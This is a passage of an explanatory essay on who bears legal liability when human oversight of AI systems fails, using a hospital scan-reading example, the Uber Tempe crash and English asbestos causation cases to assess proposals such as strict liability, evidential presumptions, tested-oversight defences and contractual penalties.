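Their account of the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019 illustrates the advice on workflow and competence, because the human in the loop had little of the information or training he needed. The cathedral's detection system sent the monitoring office a short message that did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the system first detected the fire.

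The suggestions about liability are the vaguest and do not specify who should pay, what a victim should have to prove or how a court should divide the loss. Elsewhere in the paper, Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the human fully liable unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they want designers to remain responsible for building controls against such behaviour. They also suggest that courts could learn from asbestos cases, because they think involved interaction makes it harder to trace a mistake to one party.

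### Whether more interaction makes blame harder to assign

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between making the process easier to explain and being able to identify what caused a failure. In an endpoint action, the human decides whether to use the system and later what to do with its output, so the human's effect is fairly clear. In an involved interaction, each answer changes the next question, and each question may change how the human sees the case. This exchange makes the process easier to explain, but even with a full log, it may be unclear which step caused the failure.

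The scan example suggests that the opposite can happen. Suppose the software prompts the clinician to say whether a spot was already on last year's scan. The clinician answers "yes", the software keeps "clear" as a possible result, and the patient goes home with a tumour. An investigator can check last year's scan, and if the spot was not there, the clinician made an identifiable mistake.

In an endpoint action, the log might contain only a score of 5, the word "clear" and the time. A reader could easily name the person who signed, but would struggle to tell whether the score, the screen, the workload or the clinician's own reading led to the miss. Finding Uber's part in the Tempe crash took a long official investigation, even though Chiodo and colleagues class the crash as trivial monitoring, in which attribution should be simple.

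Their argument is stronger when the questions depend on one another. If the software asks six yes-or-no questions, there are 64 possible sets of answers, and the log contains only one. Changing the third answer may lead the software to ask a fourth question that the clinician never saw, so nobody can look up how the clinician would have answered it.

An expert could put the new questions to other clinicians. If 70 out of 100 gave answers that led to a recall, a court would have evidence that a different third answer would probably have changed the result. Civil courts decide on probability rather than certainty. Mandagere reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that experts could vary the prompts to test how the AI reached its output. It adds that the Taskforce considers these difficulties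 no more severe than in cases without AI. These experiments work only if the company has kept the version of the software that the hospital used.

Chains of AI agents are a harder case. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss describe how one agent may treat another's mistake as fact and act on it irreversibly before any human reviews the chain. They want organisations to limit each system's authority in advance and agree explicitly who is responsible for what.

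The victim may not need to trace the mistake. The insurer of a self-driving car pays an injured cyclist before anyone establishes which component failed, and under the EU's Product Liability Directive a company is liable for the full loss even if a clinician's mistake contributed to it. The defendants may still dispute individual steps when they divide the compensation between them. The trade-off is therefore a problem in some cases, but good records can reduce it, and lawmakers can prevent it from harming victims.

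### What the asbestos cases decided

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that usually develops decades after a person inhales asbestos fibres. Some victims had worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not establish which exposure had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rules these victims could not win a claim against any of the employers.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords created an exception under which the victim needed only to prove that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease. The judges did not decide whether each employer then owed the whole loss or only part of it.

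The House of Lords answered that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). According to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, the judges held by four votes to one that each employer owed only a share based on its contribution to the risk. One of the victims, Mr Patterson, had worked for four careless employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure, were insolvent, as were their insurers. If the shares depended on time alone, his family could recover less than 17% of the loss.

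Law Gazette's *Damages* (2006) reports that victims' solicitors immediately called for a change to a bill then before Parliament. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma. Under the resulting rule, as the UK Supreme Court states it in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), anyone whose breach exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos, and so materially increased the risk, is liable for the whole disease.

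Chiodo and colleagues describe only the proportionate approach in their main text and mention the 2006 Act in an appendix. Under proportionate liability, an overseer who was 10% responsible would pay only 10% of the damages, as they want, but the victim would lose out if another party had no money. Joint and several liability protects the victim from that loss and leaves the defendants to settle their shares among themselves.

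Section 3 applies only to mesothelioma. If a court extended *Fairchild* to AI, it would probably follow *Barker* and hold each defendant liable only for a proportionate share of the damages, unless Parliament legislated again.

### Whether the exception could cover AI

English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow. The exception applies only if it is inherently impossible for the claimant to prove exactly how the injury happened. The defendant must have put this particular claimant at risk, and the injury must be the kind that was risked. Usually, the other possible causes must also have worked in substantially the same way as the defendant's conduct.

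*Wilsher* (1988) illustrates the last condition. A doctor negligently allowed a baby to receive too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye disease that four other conditions could have caused. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible, and in *Barker* it later distinguished *Wilsher* from the asbestos claims.

The High Court case *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health* (2026) concerned 23 claims over the deaths of people who caught Covid-19 in care homes. Master Davison rejected the Covid part of the claims without a trial. He said attempts to extend the exception beyond mesothelioma had been "almost uniformly unsuccessful", and that it was not a fallback for people who had trouble finding evidence.

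He used an example that is also relevant to AI. If cameras had filmed an asbestos worker's entire career, the recording would still not show which fibres caused the cancer. A full recording of life in a care home might well show who infected whom, so the families' problem was missing evidence rather than a limit of science.

Most claims about failed oversight would fail the same test. A record of the missed scan, including the score, the screen and how long the clinician looked, would greatly help the patient. If the hospital should have kept such a record but didn't, a separate rule allows a court to view the patient's other evidence more generously.

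An opaque AI model is a better candidate for the exception, since even its developer may not know why it gave the scan a score of 5. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggested a court might treat causation differently for a "black box". But to prove causation, the patient needs to show that a carefully developed system would probably have scored the scan higher and that the clinician would then have recalled them, which does not require knowing how the model calculated the score. Experiments could provide evidence of both.

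The exception would matter more to patients whose clinicians had too many scans to read. In the earlier example, the longer list raised the number of misses from 20 to 35 in every 100 tumours, so a patient whose tumour was missed has only a 43% chance of having been harmed by the longer list. *Sienkiewicz* discusses a test that treats a factor as the cause if it more than doubled the risk, but the longer list multiplied the risk by only 1.75.

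Suppose each missed tumour causes a loss of £100,000, so the extra 15 misses cost patients £1.5 million. If the only careless act was setting the longer list, the rules lead to very different liability bills.

| Rule | Each of the 35 patients receives | The hospital pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Fairchild*, with proportionate shares as in *Barker* | About £43,000 | £1.5 million |
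| *Fairchild*, with liability for the whole loss | £100,000 | £3.5 million |

With proportionate shares, the hospital pays in total for exactly the harm its decision caused, although 15 patients get too little and 20 get money for a tumour that the clinician would have missed anyway. Getting the total right is a good argument for proportionate shares when nobody can tell which patients the defendant harmed. Parliament would probably have to legislate for this rule, because a court is unlikely to adopt it after the House of Lords narrowly refused to extend the exception to medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott*.

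If several mistakes clearly contributed to one injury, the patient may not need the asbestos exception. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law* reports the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Each has made a material contribution to the damage. A patient could argue that a misleading score and an excessive workload combined in the same way, but would need evidence that both affected this scan, because *Rehman* confirms that increasing the risk of harm is different from contributing to the harm.

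### Who pays when the developer is insolvent

Suppose the patient proves that the developer, the hospital and the clinician all carelessly caused the missed tumour. The court sets damages at £600,000 and puts the developer's share at 50%, the hospital's at 40% and the clinician's at 10%. The developer is insolvent and has no insurance. The hospital employs the clinician, so it is liable for the clinician's share as well as its own.

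| | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays for its own share | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| Hospital pays for the clinician's share | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Hospital pays for the developer's share | Nothing | £300,000 |
| Patient recovers | £300,000 | £600,000 |

Joint and several liability is the ordinary English rule, so the patient would recover the full £600,000. The hospital could claim £300,000 from the developer but would probably recover none of it. The hospital chose the developer and could have checked its finances or insisted on insurance, whereas the patient could do neither, so there is a case for leaving the loss with the hospital, even if that may seem harsh when it was only 40% responsible.

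A self-employed clinician would be much worse off. The patient could claim the whole £600,000 from the clinician, whose share is only 10%. If the hospital and the clinician then split the loss 4 to 1, in line with their shares, the clinician would bear £120,000, twice the original share. Parliament could prevent this by keeping joint and several liability for organisations while limiting individual overseers to their own shares. The patient could still recover everything from the hospital, and the clinician would owe at most £60,000.

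### Five legal rules and a contractual penalty

These calculations assume that the patient has already won. The choice of rule also affects what the patient must prove and how companies and hospitals behave before anyone is hurt.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | The operator or its insurer | The AI system caused the harm | Preventing harm by any means, including not using AI |
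| Presumption against a deployer with a poorly equipped overseer | The deployer | The overseer lacked time, information or authority | Realistic workloads and good records |
| Defence for tested oversight | Nobody, if the defence succeeds and no one else is liable | Fault, to which the defendant can reply with test results | Checking whether people catch mistakes |
| Protection for overseers acting in good faith | The employer or another organisation | The same as now, but against the organisation | Honest judgement and reporting of problems |
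| Negligence based on system design | The developer, the deployer or both | A reasonable design would have prevented the harm | Better screens, training and monitoring |
| Contractual penalty | The provider, to its client | The provider's service failed | Keeping skilled people available |

**Strict liability for operators.** The operator would be liable for harm the AI system caused, and the patient would not have to prove that the clinician read the scan carelessly. But it is hard to decide which harm the system caused. Suppose clinicians miss 20 of every 100 tumours on their own and 14 with the software. If the operator pays for all 14, a hospital that uses the software could pay more than one that refuses it and pays only for careless mistakes. If the operator pays only for misses that would not have happened without the software, the patient has to prove what the clinician would have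 done alone. This problem is much smaller for cars, because it is usually obvious that the car hit the cyclist.

Htin objects in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that strict liability could act as a tax on innovation, threaten open-source development and suit static products better than AI that changes after release. The objection about changing AI is weaker in the EU, where the new directive covers defects that arise while the manufacturer still controls updates. The open-source concern applies more to developers than to a hospital that operates the system.

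Operators could face more liability even without a strict liability rule. Mandagere notes that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. Artzt and deVadoss similarly argue that legal duties should follow an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review.

**A presumption against the deployer.** Artzt and deVadoss consider oversight meaningful only if someone has enough information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it causes harm. Lawmakers could turn these criteria into a rule of evidence. If a patient harmed by an AI error proved that the clinician overseeing the system lacked one of them, the court would presume that this was why the clinician missed the error, and the hospital would have to disprove it. This presumption would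 link the defendant's fault to the human's decision, rather than to the AI's output as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done.

In the workload example, there is a 57% chance that the clinician would have missed the tumour even with a shorter list, so the hospital could rebut the presumption with the same statistics that defeated the patient's claim under the ordinary rule. To help the patient, the law would have to require the hospital to produce evidence about the particular scan, such as an expert's opinion that the tumour was practically invisible. The presumption should also apply to the developer if its screen did not show the information the clinician needed.

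**A defence for tested oversight.** To test its clinicians' oversight, a hospital could add old scans with known tumours and misleadingly low scores to their lists, without telling them which ones. If the clinicians found 80 out of 100 tumours, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. If they found eight out of ten, it would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be useful. The tests would also have to be run under normal working conditions.

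Htin proposes a different kind of safe harbour, in which following any widely recognised standard is initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects companies that follow a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, or another nationally recognised one. Such protection gives companies more certainty, but test results are better evidence of oversight, because a hospital could complete all the paperwork while its clinicians missed most of the software's errors.

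A hospital's good results should not defeat every claim against it. If clinicians catch 80% of the errors, patients harmed by the other 20% still have losses. It would be better to let the hospital use its results to defend itself against an allegation of carelessness, but not against a strict liability claim.

**Protection for good faith.** According to Htin, people blame social workers who use algorithms to assess families for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Protection from personal liability would let them concentrate on the family's case. Chiodo and colleagues' exception for malice and serious negligence would be a sensible limit.

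If the law treated an overseer as having done nothing wrong, the victim might lose the claim against the employer too, because an employer's vicarious liability depends on an employee's wrong. The law should instead keep the employer liable but prevent anyone from recovering money from the overseer. Self-employed radiologists would gain more financially from this than NHS clinicians, whose trusts already pay. It would not protect either group from a manager who punished them for overriding the software, so that protection would need a separate rule.

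**Negligence based on design.** Htin would keep negligence but change what courts examine. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities, developers would have to show that their systems were robust, and both would have to monitor and report failures. For example, a judge might have to give reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score. Hospitals would have to train clinicians on the software's mistakes as well as its normal use.

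Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the hospital sees 20 patients with tumours a year, the longer list raises the expected number of misses from four to seven, and each miss costs £100,000. The three extra misses then add £300,000 to the expected annual loss. If another radiologist would prevent them for £150,000 a year, the hospital is negligent not to hire one.

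This focuses on the hospital's decision instead of one clinician's lapse. It proves carelessness but does not help any of the seven patients prove causation. Htin also proposes that unexplained harm should create a rebuttable presumption that the developer was negligent, but that presumption would not help the patients prove causation either.

Htin argues that the burden of checking an AI's output approaches infinity if the AI detects patterns that no human can see. This is true of a clinician who has only the image. But the hospital may have other options, such as ordering a different test, so a court should compare the burden of all realistic precautions.

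### Bauer's model of penalties and oversight

A company might sell scan readings done by software and promise that its own radiologists will catch the software's mistakes. While the software works well, the hospital can hardly tell how good these radiologists are. In Bauer's 2026 model, a contractual penalty signals their quality, because a company with poor human backup could not afford to promise a large payment for each failure.

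The penalty must exceed the loss because the hospital cannot prove every failure. If each failure costs the hospital £100,000 and it can prove 60% of them, the penalty has to be at least £100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about £167,000, which is 1.67 times the loss. If the hospital checks the results with AI built on the same base model as the company's software, both may make the same mistake. If this reduces the share of failures the hospital can prove to 42%, the penalty has to rise to 2.38 times the loss.

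English courts will not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court could recognise an interest in preserving human backup, but only where penalties can be used to distinguish good providers from bad ones. Penalties can serve this purpose only if courts enforce large enough ones, so expectations about the law can become self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, penalties cannot be used to tell providers apart by quality, and courts see no further interest to protect.

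In Bauer's calibration for England, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. If companies expect courts to enforce less than that, their expectations fall towards the actual loss, and if they expect more, their expectations settle at a higher multiple. A provider also has to be able to pay, so a long withdrawal of insurance could push the market below the tipping point, and restoring the insurance would not reverse this. In the model, a withdrawal of only one period has no lasting effect.

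These results depend on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the preservation of professional skill as a legitimate interest. The model also assumes that companies write the largest penalty the law might allow, and its main values come from legal sources and an earlier model, not data on how contracts perform. A computer proof checked the central logic, but it cannot establish how judges will behave. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which the paper discloses.

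The practical danger may be small, because Bauer accepts that parties could word their contracts to avoid the penalty rule. For instance, the hospital could agree to pay part of the fee only if the company's radiologists passed regular tests. A patient would benefit only indirectly, since any penalty would go to the hospital.

### How the proposals fit the three setups

In the hospital, the same proposal would raise different issues depending on what the clinician could change.

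| Proposal | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | The hospital pays whether or not the clinician could have stopped the result | The hospital pays even though the clinician signed | The hospital pays without anyone tracing the wrong answer |
| Presumption against the deployer | Easy to trigger, because the clinician cannot correct a result | Applies if the clinician had too little time or saw only the score | Applies if the clinician lacked time or information at an important question |
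| Defence for tested oversight | Test whether clinicians stop harmful results | Test whether they reject wrong scores | Test the final result as well as the separate answers |
| Protection for good faith | Covers a failure to notice a problem, but not deliberate neglect | Covers an honest misreading, but not signing without looking | Covers honest answers, but not knowingly false ones |
| Negligence based on design | Was a stop button enough to prevent this harm? | Did the clinician see the score too early, or have too many scans? | Were the questions clear, useful and few enough to answer carefully? |
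| Contractual penalty | Covers a failure to stop harmful results | Covers a failure to correct wrong scores | Must be larger if failures are harder to prove |

### Gaming, cost and weaker care

If the law reduced a company's liability for using involved interaction, the company could add questions for the overseer just to qualify. Chiodo and colleagues defined a real query partly to prevent setups that involve humans in name only. But a question can change a report without giving the clinician a realistic chance to change the diagnosis. A safer rule would base liability on the overseer's time, information and authority, and on how many errors people catch in tests.

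Companies could game these measures too. A hospital might test its clinicians on a quiet morning and give them twice as many scans for the rest of the week. Random testing would make this harder. A developer could also put risky software in a subsidiary with few assets, so joint and several liability works best alongside compulsory insurance.

Better oversight takes time. If involved interaction added one minute to each of 120 daily scans, the clinician would need another two hours a day. The hospital would have to hire more staff or make patients wait longer, and delay can harm someone with cancer. Testing takes less time, since reading 100 test scans at four minutes each takes under seven hours. A small clinic might still struggle to find enough suitable scans, so several clinics could run the tests together.

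Overseers might take less care if nobody could sue them, but they would still face discipline and the loss of their professional reputation, and employers already pay for most of their employees' mistakes. In Tempe, the threat of dismissal and prosecution did not stop the driver from looking away from the road. Making the hospital liable would give it a reason to notice that a clinician was signing off each scan in four seconds, and to find out whether the clinician was careless or had too many scans to read.
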